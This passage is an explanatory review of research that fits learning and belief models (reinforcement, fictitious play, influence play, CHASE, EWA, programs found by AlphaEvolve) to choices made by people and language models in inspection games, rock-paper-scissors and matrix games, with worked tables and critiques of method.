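Sixty-seven people played, and the researchers told them that the employer was another person. The language models formed seven groups. DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had two groups, one with a plain prompt and one with a prompt that asked the model to predict the employer's move before each choice, as Akata and colleagues had done with GPT-4. GPT-5 played only with the plain prompt because it already reasons before answering. There were 100 copies of GPT-5 and 49 or 50 copies in every other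 group. All of them saw the last ten rounds.

### Four rules for the same choices

A reinforcement learner keeps a score V for each action. After each round it moves the score of the action it took, j, towards the payoff R that it received, at a speed η:

V(j) ← V(j) + η · (R − V(j))

A fictitious player tracks p, the probability that the employer will not inspect. Let N be 1 if the employer did not inspect in the last round and 0 if it did. Then

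p ← p + η · (N − p)

Working is worth 50 − 100p points more than shirking, so the player leans towards work when p is below one half.

Influence play, which Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty introduced in 2008, adds the employer's likely reaction to the employee's last move:

p ← p + η · (N − p) + w · (W − q)

Here W is 1 if the employee worked and 0 if it shirked, and q is the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer assigned to work. The employee infers q from p, because an employer who seldom inspects must expect a lot of work. If the employee works when the employer expected shirking, p rises, because the employer will then inspect less. The weight w (κ in the paper) sets the strength of this effect, and with w = 0 the rule reduces to fictitious play. All three rules apply the logit formula to the advantage of working.

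Under the fourth rule, the employee works with a constant probability and doesn't learn. Sohail and colleagues call this the mixed-equilibrium model, but they estimate the probability separately for each player, so it can describe anyone who chooses at random at a steady rate. They give the employee's equilibrium rate of working as 50%, but their formula for q implies 20%, the rate at which the employer is indifferent about inspecting. This slip doesn't affect the fits.

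The table shows a single update from p = 0.5, where q is 0.2, with η and w both set to 0.3.

| Last round | p under fictitious play | Better next move | p under influence play | Better next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked, inspected | 0.35 | Work | 0.59 | Shirk |
| Worked, not inspected | 0.65 | Shirk | 0.89 | Shirk |
| Shirked, inspected | 0.35 | Work | 0.29 | Work |
| Shirked, not inspected | 0.65 | Shirk | 0.59 | Shirk |

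The two rules disagree only in the top row, where the worker has just worked and the employer has just inspected. The fictitious player works again because it has seen an inspection, and a reinforcement learner does the same because working was just rewarded. The influence player shirks because it expects the employer to be less likely to inspect after seeing work. Such rounds will be rare for an agent that hardly ever works, however long it plays.

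Despite its name, influence play has no term for future payoffs. A player who follows it anticipates the employer's reaction to a move already made, but does not choose a move to cause a reaction. The borrower in the lending game of Camerer and colleagues does, by repaying one loan to secure the next.

### Which rule fitted best

Sohail and colleagues ranked the rules by an estimate of how well each predicts observations held out one at a time. The last column gives the winning rule's log-likelihood advantage over a constant rate, divided by the number of choices.

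| Group | Points per round | Best-fitting rule | Advantage per choice over a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.2 | Influence play | 0.006 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement | 0.020 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction prompt | 27.8 | Influence play | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek, prediction prompt | 25.1 | Fictitious play | 0.308 |
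| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Constant rate | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction prompt | 22.4 | Influence play | 0.169 |

GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 earned about as much as people did, and the other five groups earned significantly less. Even the best group beat a coin toss by less than three points a round, because the employer is noisy and outguessing it gains little.

Influence play fit people's choices best, but by a surprisingly small margin. Its advantage over a constant rate was 60 units of log-likelihood across about 10,000 choices, a little over twice the standard error. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small advantage in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*. They had 122 people, 49 of them with brain damage, play against the same program, whose settings came from the average play of people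 in an earlier experiment. In models that also accounted for response times, the average Bayesian information criterion was 306.3 for influence play, 307.4 for reinforcement and 308.4 for fictitious play. People who gave more weight to the employer's reaction did earn more, with a correlation of 0.52, so the rule captures something real about differences between people, even though it predicts a person's next choice only slightly better than its rivals do.

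### Letting the fitted rules play

The results differ under the generative check, in which a fitted rule plays by itself. Sohail and colleagues simulated each group 2,000 times with its winning rule. They accepted a simulated rate if more than 97.5% of the simulations came within five percentage points of the real rate. The check excludes Gemini without the prediction prompt because no learning rule had won for that group.

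| Group | Rounds worked | Simulated | Rounds in which the choice changed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prediction prompt | 46.6% | 43.6% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek, prediction prompt | 39.6% | 34.2% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
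| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction prompt | 23.4% | 26.1% | 22.3% | 29.2% |

DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds, while the reinforcement rule selected as its best fit works in 66%. For GPT-4.1, the figures are 4.8% and 59%. A reader who knew only the selected rule would expect both agents to work in most rounds, but both almost always shirked.

The payoffs explain how the rule went wrong. DeepSeek's earnings imply that the employer inspected in about 64% of rounds. At that rate, shirking earns 18 points a round, while working would have earned 32, at least until the employer reacted. A reinforcement learner that tries working a few times learns this and gradually works more, as the simulated players did, but DeepSeek kept shirking.

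Reinforcement predicted DeepSeek's choices better than a constant rate, probably because it reproduces the model's tendency to repeat its last choice. An agent that works at random in 1.4% of rounds changes its choice in about 2.8% of them, but DeepSeek changed in only 0.4%, so its few rounds of work must have come in runs or from a few unusual copies. Like the rule "repeat the last action", reinforcement forecasts such streaks well from the real history. "Shirk nearly always" describes both unprompted models better than any of the learning rules, but it doesn't settle whether either model learnt anything.

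The simulated earnings also suggest that the simulation replayed the employer's recorded moves. DeepSeek's simulated players worked two thirds of the time and still earned more than 25 points a round, and an employer that reacted to them is unlikely to have allowed that. If the moves were replayed, even the successful simulations test only the players' side of the interaction.

Among the language models, only GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt passed on all three measures: work, earnings and how often it changed its choice. GPT-5 passed on work and earnings but changed its choice more often than an influence player with its fitted parameters would. Influence play approximates GPT-5's behaviour in this game fairly well but does not explain all of its switching.

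### What the prediction prompt changed

With the prediction prompt, the best-fitting rule changed from reinforcement to fictitious play for DeepSeek, from reinforcement to influence play for GPT-4.1, and from a constant rate to influence play for Gemini. All three language models also earned more. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prompt induced more sophisticated reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt imposed the structure that the winning rules describe. Fictitious play and influence play both predict the employer's move and then respond to the prediction, and the prompt told the models to do the same. In one description of the design, the prediction selects the matching choice. The earnings are consistent with this explanation. An employee who always responds correctly to its own prediction earns 50 points when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, so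 its share of the maximum equals its accuracy. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance and earned 56% of the maximum, DeepSeek predicted at chance and earned 50%, and Gemini predicted worse than chance and earned 45%.

An agent can play badly even when a sophisticated rule fits its behaviour best. Influence play is the most sophisticated rule on the list, and it fitted the prompted Gemini far better than a constant rate did, yet Gemini would have earned more by tossing a coin. The best-fitting rule describes how an agent's choices depend on past moves, and that dependence can have the right form even when the agent's predictions are wrong.

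Prompting an agent to reason about its opponent does not always help. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins a point for matching the hider's choice and loses one otherwise. They asked some agents to name the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against an opponent that models how others learn, this raised GPT-5.4's score per 50-round match by 9 points as hider, but by only 1.7 points as seeker, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Against an opponent playing win-stay lose-shift, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider when asked these questions, although its prompts with and without the questions also differed in other details.

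### Rock-paper-scissors against three depths

The employer in the inspection game always reasons the same way, so that game cannot show whether an agent adjusts its depth of reasoning. To test this, Sohail and colleagues had agents play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs. They replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z for the language models, which tend to favour some of the usual names. A win scored 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

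The opponent programs come from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026). A level-0 program tends to repeat its most frequent recent moves. A level-1 program chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 program chooses the best response to a level-1 opponent. If both sides have mostly been playing rock, level 0 therefore tends to play rock again, level 1 paper, and level 2 scissors.

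| Program's depth | What it expects from the player | What it plays | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | Rock, out of habit | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Paper, to beat the program's rock | Scissors | Rock |

The winning reply is always one level deeper than the program's reasoning. To find it, the player must attend to the program's habits when the program is at level 0 or 2, and to the player's own habits when it is at level 1, because the program's reasoning starts from those habits.

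Buergi and colleagues built the Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment model, or CHASE, to describe players who work out which kind of opponent they face. Such a player has a maximum depth and considers every opponent below it. For each of those levels, the model calculates how likely the opponent's latest move was, and Bayes' rule updates the player's belief:

new belief in level k ∝ old belief in level k × probability of the move under level k

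The player then predicts the next move by averaging over the levels, weighted by its belief in each, and responds to the prediction with some noise. In the example, suppose the player begins with a belief of one third in each level, and each level makes its typical move 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. If the opponent plays scissors, belief in level 2 rises to 60%. A second such round raises it to about 82%. But if the player had mostly been playing scissors, rock would have been the typical move of both level 0 and level 1, so seeing rock would not have distinguished them.

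The theory-of-mind model also allows for opponents of several depths, but it uses a simpler update than Bayes' rule. It assigns a confidence to each depth and raises that confidence when the depth correctly predicts the opponent's move. Its lowest level responds to the opponent's past moves and is therefore similar to level 1 in CHASE, so depths from the two models are not interchangeable. The other candidate models were reinforcement, fictitious play, full EWA and self-tuning EWA.

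| Group | Change in points per round for each extra step of opponent depth | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.03 | CHASE |
| GPT-5 | +0.06 | Theory of mind |
| DeepSeek | −0.23 | CHASE |
| DeepSeek, prediction prompt | −0.12 | Fictitious play |

GPT-5 scored highest against every program, and it was the only group whose score rose as the programs reasoned more deeply. That result does not depend on a fitted model, and it is the study's best evidence that a language model used its opponent's behaviour to choose how to respond.

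The best-fitting model gives only limited information about how a player reasons. For GPT-5, CHASE fitted the choices as closely as the theory-of-mind model did but ranked lower because it has five parameters instead of three. The difference between people and GPT-5 in the last column is therefore not evidence that they reason differently. DeepSeek had the same best-fitting model as people, but its steep decline is explained by the fact that fewer than 2% of its artificial participants had an estimated maximum depth of 3, the depth required to recognise a level-2 opponent.

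The prediction prompt moved DeepSeek towards fictitious play, the opposite of its effect in the inspection game. Fictitious play is CHASE with the maximum depth fixed at 1, so the prompted agents seem to have stopped considering what kind of opponent they faced. If an opponent has often played rock, a fictitious player plays paper, and a level-2 program beats that with scissors. The prompt left DeepSeek's overall earnings unchanged, but they fell less steeply against deeper opponents. On this evidence, the prompt made DeepSeek's play more uniform rather than more sophisticated.

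### Beliefs that nobody reported

Sohail and colleagues also used CHASE to estimate each participant's belief about its opponent's level in each round. GPT-5's estimated beliefs led to the right reply against all three programs. Those of DeepSeek and people did so against level 0, partly against level 1 and not against level 2.

CHASE calculates these beliefs from both sides' moves and a few fitted parameters; the participants did not state them. If the parameters describe a deep and attentive player, and the program's moves reveal its level, the calculated belief will usually be correct. The programs were a simplified form of CHASE, which makes their levels easy to infer with CHASE. The analysis left out the 45.4% of rounds in which no level had a belief above one half. A participant's share of correct rounds did not significantly predict its score in any group, though copies of one language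 model may be too alike for such a correlation to appear.

Each person played all three programs, but each copy of a language model played only one, for 40 rounds. To fit the models, Sohail and colleagues combined every three copies into one participant, which turned 566 copies of GPT-5 into 188 participants. Combining copies probably had little effect on the estimates, because the fitted models reset their beliefs before each new opponent and reshuffling the copies made no significant difference. The results show that individual copies of GPT-5 found good replies to an unfamiliar opponent within 40 rounds, but not whether they could detect a change of opponent, because no copy faced more than one.

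In the inspection game, parameters barely varied between copies of the same language model. People with a higher w changed their choices more and earned more, which is a reason to trust the parameter. Sohail and colleagues could not establish the same for the language models, and consider these relationships interpretable only for people. When they used the same loose priors for the language models as for people, the models' estimates became unstable. The very small p-values in comparisons between groups were also calculated by treating 50 copies of one model, mostly run at a temperature of zero, as 50 individuals.

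The human benchmark depends on who plays and under what conditions. CHASE assigned a maximum depth of 3 to 93% of the GPT-5 participants and 43% of the people in this study, who played online. In Buergi and colleagues' Zurich experiments, 79% of people reached that depth against similar programs. People had three seconds for each choice and no record of earlier rounds, while GPT-5 saw the last ten rounds and had no time limit. Instructions also matter. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), people beat sophisticated programs when they believed they were playing one another, but lost to the same programs when they believed they were gambling in a casino.

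All the opponents were programs with fixed parameters, so they did not become harder to predict when a player anticipated their moves. The results show that GPT-5 can outplay such an opponent, but not whether it can outplay one that changes its method after losing.

### Comparing forecasts with the opponent's true beliefs

Xie and colleagues object that a fitted model can describe an agent's choices without matching the calculation that produced them. Their programmed opponents, like those of Sohail and colleagues, update beliefs by known rules. The researchers asked the agent for its beliefs instead of inferring them from its choices, then compared its answers with the values inside the opponent's program.

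GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning effort) could carry out the recursion when it knew the rules, coming within 0.001 of the opponent's true probability of each move in 52 of 54 cases. When it had only the history of play, its reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than a constant guess, with an average squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. Asking for these reports did not reliably improve its forecasts of the opponent's next move.

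Xie and colleagues then replaced GPT-5.4's own report with the opponent's true belief. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%, so it was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one. These figures come from only six matches, but the gap is wide.

An agent can still do well without accurate beliefs. With two actions, any forecast on the correct side of 50% leads to the same best reply, whether it is 51% or 95%. Influence play fits GPT-5's moves in the inspection game well, but GPT-5 could be either keeping a running estimate of the employer's expectations or following a habit of alternating that happens to suit this employer. Xie and colleagues propose games in which tracking beliefs and following a simple habit would lead to different moves.

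## Rock-paper-scissors over 300 rounds: a standard learning model and its rivals

The models in the previous experiments came from lists that researchers had drawn up with human players in mind. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for models and compared those it found with a version of EWA.

Their human data come from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices against 15 programmed opponents, or bots. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and a win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In November and December 2025, Wang and colleagues had each of four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B) play 20 games against every bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

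Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The other eight, which are adaptive, count patterns in the player's moves, predict the next move and always play what beats it. The table describes five of the fifteen. A step forward means going from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock.

| Bot | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed rule | Takes a step forward from its own last move |
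| 4 | Fixed rule | Copies the player's last move |
| 7 | Fixed rule | Chooses its step from the last result and its own previous step |
| 8 | Adaptive | Counts how often the player steps forward, steps back or repeats |
| 14 | Adaptive | Counts which move the player makes after each pair of moves |

### What a predictable opponent is worth

In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time. A player who does this earns an average of (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.67 points a round, whatever the opponent plays. That adds up to about 200 points over 300 rounds. Such a player can't be exploited, but also gains nothing from an opponent's habits. A player who knows a fixed bot's rule wins at least 90% of rounds and so earns an average of at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6 points a round, or at least 780 over 300 rounds.

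Leaving the equilibrium is riskier against the adaptive bots, because any pattern in the player's moves gives them something to predict. People and GPT OSS 120B won less often than a random player would against the two hardest of these bots. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 did only slightly better than random play against those bots.

These three models also won more often than people against the fixed-rule bots, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, people won about as often. The gap was largest for two bots whose next step depends on whether they have just won, lost or tied. People and GPT OSS 120B stayed close to chance against both. Neither people nor any of the models beat Bot 7 reliably. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as games went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that difficulty with long prompts caused the drop.

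The language models had an advantage over people because their prompt listed every earlier round, up to 299 of them, before each move. People saw the result of each round as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. The lack of a written record may partly explain why people learned more slowly, although GPT OSS 120B had the record and still did worse than people.

### EWA with a memory of two rounds

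Ordinary EWA keeps one attraction for each move, so it can learn that paper has done well, but not that paper does well after rock. Wang and colleagues extended sophisticated EWA, in which a player anticipates that the opponent is learning. Their contextual sophisticated EWA keeps a separate set of attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds. Two players with three moves each can produce 3⁴ = 81 histories. For each history, the model keeps three attractions from the player's point of view and three from the opponent's, making 486 in all.

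After each round, the model updates the attractions for the history that preceded it. It then looks up the current history and forecasts the opponent's move by mixing two possibilities, an opponent who follows EWA and one who anticipates the player. Finally, it mixes the player's own EWA choice with a noisy best response to that forecast:

P(move) = α · P(sophisticated choice) + (1 − α) · P(EWA choice)

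Here α describes how far a single player acts like a sophisticated one, rather than the share of such players in a population.

The model has ten parameters: four EWA parameters for each side and the two mixing weights. Over 300 rounds, each of the 81 histories occurs fewer than four times on average, so the model may learn slowly unless the same few keep recurring. The forecasting step may also contain a mistake. The text describes a sophisticated opponent who responds to the player's likely move, but the printed algorithm calculates the response to the opponent's own likely move. If the code does the same, the baseline is weaker than the theory it represents.

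### Searching for a better model

The first rival was a recurrent neural network, which processes a game round by round and updates a summary stored as a set of internal numbers. It can learn almost any pattern, but the numbers are hard to interpret.

The second rival was a set of short programs found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones. The search began with a program that gave all three moves the same probability, and Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the changes. Each candidate program took in the latest moves and payoff, updated its stored values, and returned probabilities for the player's next move. Candidates could have at most ten adjustable parameters, so they had no more than EWA.

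AlphaEvolve scored programs on both fit and simplicity. The measure of complexity was Halstead effort, which estimates how hard a program is to understand:

effort = (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

N₁ is the total number of operators, such as plus signs, and N₂ is the total number of operands, such as variables. η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and distinct operands. A program remained a candidate if no other program was both simpler and a better fit.

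The search used only the odd-numbered games. To evaluate a program, Wang and colleagues split the even-numbered games in half, fitted the parameters to one half and predicted the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated the whole procedure three times for every method and reported the best result, which slightly favours methods whose results vary from run to run.

The discovered programs predicted held-out choices better than contextual EWA for people and for all four language models (all p < 0.001). EWA clearly beat the equilibrium baseline, which gives every choice a probability of one third. The neural network did about as well as the programs for people and GPT OSS 120B, but worse for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting.

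Even a good program leaves much of the agent's play unexplained. For example, a simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a normalised likelihood of 0.491, which means it typically assigned a probability of about one half to the move Gemini made.

### What the programs keep track of

Many programs of different lengths fitted almost equally well, so for each type of player Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best. All five programs combine two parts. One learns the value of each move from its payoffs, and the other records the opponent's moves and uses that record to choose the next move.

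| Player | What the value of a move depends on | Record of the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| People | The player's last move and the opponent's recent frequencies | How often each move occurs |
| GPT OSS 120B | Only the move itself | How often each move occurs |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Both players' last moves | How often each move follows each other move |
| GPT 5.1 | Both players' last moves | How often each move follows each pair of moves |

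These are the components of EWA, arranged differently. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1, but not the one for people, also adjust the values of moves the player did not make, as EWA does when δ is above zero. The poor performance of contextual EWA is therefore evidence against that particular design rather than against combining payoffs with predictions.

Bot 1 illustrates what the Gemini models' record can do. Suppose the bot follows its rule for ten rounds: rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors, rock. The table shows how many times each move came right after rock, paper or scissors, and the last row gives the plain frequencies.

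| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After rock** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **After paper** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **After scissors** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All ten rounds** | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The bot has just played rock and will play paper next. A player with the conditioned table looks at the first row, expects paper, plays scissors and wins. A player with only the plain frequencies expects rock, the most common move by a small margin, so it plays paper and ties.

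The second player will not do better by giving recent rounds more weight. It will then always judge the bot's last move to be the most likely and play the move that beats it, which is also the move the bot's rule selects next. The two tie whenever the bot follows its rule, and the player earns nothing, whereas choosing at random would earn 0.67 points a round.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models won more because they kept more complex records of their opponents. The Bot 1 example supports this, but the programs differ in more than their records. The two bots that people struggled with most react to the last result. A count of which move follows which can predict such a bot only while the result stays the same. The values based on both players' last moves can work after any result, because those two moves determine who won. The program for people replaces the opponent's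 last move with an average over recent moves, which may lose some of this information. How much is lost depends on a fitted learning rate, and at a high enough rate the average is almost identical to the last move. Table size alone therefore doesn't show how much a player remembers.

The difference between GPT 5.1 and the Gemini models deserves even less weight. When Wang and colleagues refitted each program to the other players' choices, the programs for these three models were nearly interchangeable, and swapping them lowered normalised likelihood by at most 0.017. The program for people predicted the language models' choices significantly less well, and vice versa.

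### Remembering more is not reasoning further

Wang and colleagues classify all five programs as level 1. Each one learns from what the opponent has done, and none considers that the opponent may be predicting the player. GPT 5.1's program keeps nine times as many counts as the program for people, but it does not take a further step of reasoning. (The label fits the program for people only loosely. It uses the opponent's frequencies to decide which learned values to consult, and its code contains no payoff table from which to calculate a best response.)

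Bot 8 can distinguish memory from depth. Suppose the player has played rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors. The bot has detected that the player always steps forward, and it has won every round from the third on. What happens from round seven depends on whether the player chooses by memory or by depth.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot expects from the player | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Rock |
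| Bot plays | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Paper |
| Choice from a table of the bot's moves | | | | | Scissors | Rock |
| Choice of a level-2 player | | | | | Scissors | Scissors |

In round seven, both players choose scissors and win, but for different reasons. The player with the table has seen the bot follow rock with paper. The level-2 player works out that the bot expects it to step forward again, from scissors to rock, and will therefore play paper.

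Their choices differ in round eight. The player has now repeated a move once, after five steps forward, so the bot still expects a step forward and plays paper again. The level-2 player anticipates this, plays scissors and wins. The table contains one earlier case of paper, followed by scissors, so the player who relies on it expects scissors, plays rock and loses. GPT 5.1's larger table leads to the same mistake, because the only earlier case of rock then paper was also followed by scissors.

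A choice in a single round can thus look like deep reasoning when memory alone could explain it. The round-eight choice is a small example of the kind of test that Xie and colleagues propose.

### Why GPT-5 appeared to reason more deeply

Sohail and colleagues found that models with second-order reasoning fitted GPT-5 best, while GPT 5.1's program here is level 1. At least five differences between the studies could explain the different results.

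One difference between the studies is the opponents. Against a bot that follows a fixed rule, a player wins by finding the pattern, and thinking about the bot's beliefs adds nothing. GPT-5 faced programs built to reward deeper strategic reasoning, but a player could have beaten some of them by remembering past moves. If recent moves count most, the level-2 program follows rock with scissors, scissors with paper and paper with rock. Apart from noise, it does this in every round, as Wang and colleagues' Bot 2 does, so a table of which move follows which would predict it. Similarly, an employee in the inspection game could learn that inspections become rarer after work by counting what happens after working.

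The lists of candidate models may matter even more. None of the models that Sohail and colleagues fitted keeps a table of which move follows which. A player who used such a table would have been assigned to the closest listed model, possibly one with recursive reasoning. Wang and colleagues included recursion only in contextual EWA. AlphaEvolve could have written a recursive program, but the search favoured short ones. Wang and colleagues also fitted one program to games against all 15 bots, so deeper reasoning used only against the adaptive bots could have been averaged out. Fitting both sets of models to both sets of games would distinguish between these possibilities without new experiments.

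Payoffs are a less likely cause. GPT-5 gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a defeat, whereas here a win added three times as much as a loss subtracted. This difference can change the best move when the forecast is uncertain. If a player expects the opponent to play rock with probability 50%, paper 15% and scissors 35%, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Player's move | Win 3, tie 0, loss −1 | Win 1, tie 0, loss −1 |
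|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Paper | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Scissors | −0.05 | −0.35 |

Paper is the best choice under the first set of payoffs and rock under the second, but the player would arrive at the same forecast in the same way under both. The prompt that Wang and colleagues print also lists only wins, ties and losses, without points. In a separate check, they multiplied the payoffs by ten, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash still fitted the new games fairly well, with a normalised likelihood of 0.462. This tested the effect of the size of the payoffs, but not of the ratio of wins to losses.

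The model versions also differ, since Sohail and colleagues used the August 2025 release of GPT-5. Nobody has given the same version both tasks, so a real change between GPT-5 and GPT 5.1 remains possible. The amount of history in the prompt seems at least as important, because counting patterns is far more useful with a long record. GPT-5's prompt contained ten rounds, which give nine transitions, or about three for each row of the conditioned table. By the end of a game, GPT 5.1's prompt contained about a hundred transitions for each row.

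Given these differences, the two results do not contradict each other. GPT-5's high scores against all three programs could come from remembering patterns, reasoning about the opponent, or both.

### Programs as hypotheses

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, and do not claim that they describe how any player decides. They offer two kinds of supporting evidence. The first is that nearly all the programs that survived the search, both for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, learn the values of moves, and most of those that fitted well also model the opponent. This support is weaker than it seems, because the same language model wrote all the programs. It was instructed to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and to model human players, so it was likely to try these ideas regardless of whose choices it was fitting.

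Second, they replayed the recorded games and had each program choose a move in every round. The programs' win rates were close to the real ones, especially against opponents that followed fixed rules. Each program always saw the real history up to that point rather than a history of its own moves, so this was not a generative check.

Most participants played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted the program for people with a single set of parameters for everyone. Wilcox found a bias towards reinforcement in pooled data, which could be why the program ignores forgone payoffs. The program also describes an average player, and Wang and colleagues expect expert players to keep better track of their opponents.

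### A parallel search on human data

*Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, by Xie, Yu and colleagues, introduces a similar method called AutoBM and tests it only on people. A different team ran the hide-and-seek study. AutoBM works with written descriptions rather than editing code as AlphaEvolve does. A language model proposes a formula term by term, with a reason for each term, and a second model turns the description into code. After the parameters are fitted, the first model reviews which choices the formula predicts badly and which terms help, then recombines the useful terms. The search examined about 200 candidates.

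One test used 500 series of rock-paper-scissors, each 50 rounds long. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per choice, where lower is better, and how often the move predicted as most probable was the one played.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBM | 1.074 | 44.3% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.095 | 35.9% |
| Fictitious play | 1.099 | 33.2% |
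| Equilibrium | 1.099 | 33.3% |

The best formula scores each move using three terms. The first favours moves the player has made recently, the second penalises moves used often in the last few rounds, and the third favours moves that won in those rounds. The opponent's moves affect the scores only by determining which of the player's moves won, and the formula does not predict the opponent's next move.

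By contrast, the program that AlphaEvolve found for people does track how often the opponent plays each move. The two searches used different games and opponents, and only AlphaEvolve's explicitly penalised complexity, so the contrast does not establish whether people generally model their opponents in this game. AutoBM's advantage is also smaller than its 44% accuracy suggests. Its log-likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of 0.342 for the move a person made, compared with 0.333 for random choice.

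## Matrix games against hidden types: do beliefs follow Bayes' rule and guide choices?

An agent that chooses the worse action in a third of rounds may have wrong beliefs about its opponent in those rounds, or it may have correct beliefs and respond badly to them. These explanations cannot be distinguished by fitting a model to choices alone. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore measured beliefs separately from choices in three open-weight language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

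The main game has two players, two actions (A and B), and random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that is not given in the prompt. The prompt gives the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, then asks for the next action. In some versions, it adds that the opponent is one of two types and gives each type's probability of playing A.

Sobotka and colleagues simulated the earlier rounds, including the moves that the prompt attributes to the model. The experiment therefore tests how a model interprets a record of play, not how it learns from its own choices. A record in which "you" played at random may also make the model more likely to keep playing at random.

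### Two ways to measure a belief

The simpler way is to show the model the same record and ask it what the opponent's strategy or type is. The other way uses a linear probe. As a language model processes the end of a prompt, each of its layers holds thousands of numbers. A linear probe computes weighted sums of these numbers and converts the sums into probabilities for the possible answers. Sobotka and colleagues fitted the weights to games in which they knew the right answer, without changing the language model, and tested the probe on other games.

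For four of five hidden quantities in the matrix games, a poker variant and a word game, probes of the models' internal states were more accurate than the models' own statements. That alone proves little, because the probes had learnt from thousands of correct answers. In a control experiment with Llama, a linear predictor that used only the payoffs and moves in the prompt estimated the opponent's fixed strategy almost as well as the probe did, but identified the opponent's type no better than chance. Llama's internal states must therefore contain some inference about types. For the fixed strategy, the probe may recover little more than how often the opponent has played A.

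A "belief" here is information that a probe can recover just before the model answers. Recovering this information does not show that the model uses it.

### One update by Bayes' rule

Suppose that type 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and type 2 with probability 0.4. Type 1 is twice as likely to play A, so seeing an A doubles the odds of type 1 and adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds. Type 2 is three times as likely to play B, so seeing a B subtracts ln 3, or about 1.10. These amounts are the same in every round. The last column of the table shows a player whose updates are all half the correct size.

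| Opponent's moves so far | Odds of type 1 | Probability of type 1 | Probability with half-sized updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 2 : 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| A, A | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| A, A, B | 4 : 3 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

To compare a model's updates with the correct ones, write b(t) for its probability of type 1 after round t, and π₁ and π₂ for the probabilities that the two types give to the move observed in that round:

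observed update = ln[b(t) / (1 − b(t))] − ln[b(t−1) / (1 − b(t−1))]

correct update = ln(π₁ / π₂)

The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the observed and correct updates across many games. The slope of the regression line through the same points measures how large the observed updates are relative to the correct ones. The player in the last column has a coefficient of 1 but a slope of 0.5. A player whose updates are noisy but the right size on average has a slope of 1 and a coefficient below 1.

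In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) introduced the coefficient for ordinary text. For example, they measured how much a remark about someone's reading tastes changed the probability a model gave to each possible favourite novelist. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. Larger models had higher coefficients, but every model updated too little. The paper lists slopes for ten models, ranging from 0.30 to 0.48.

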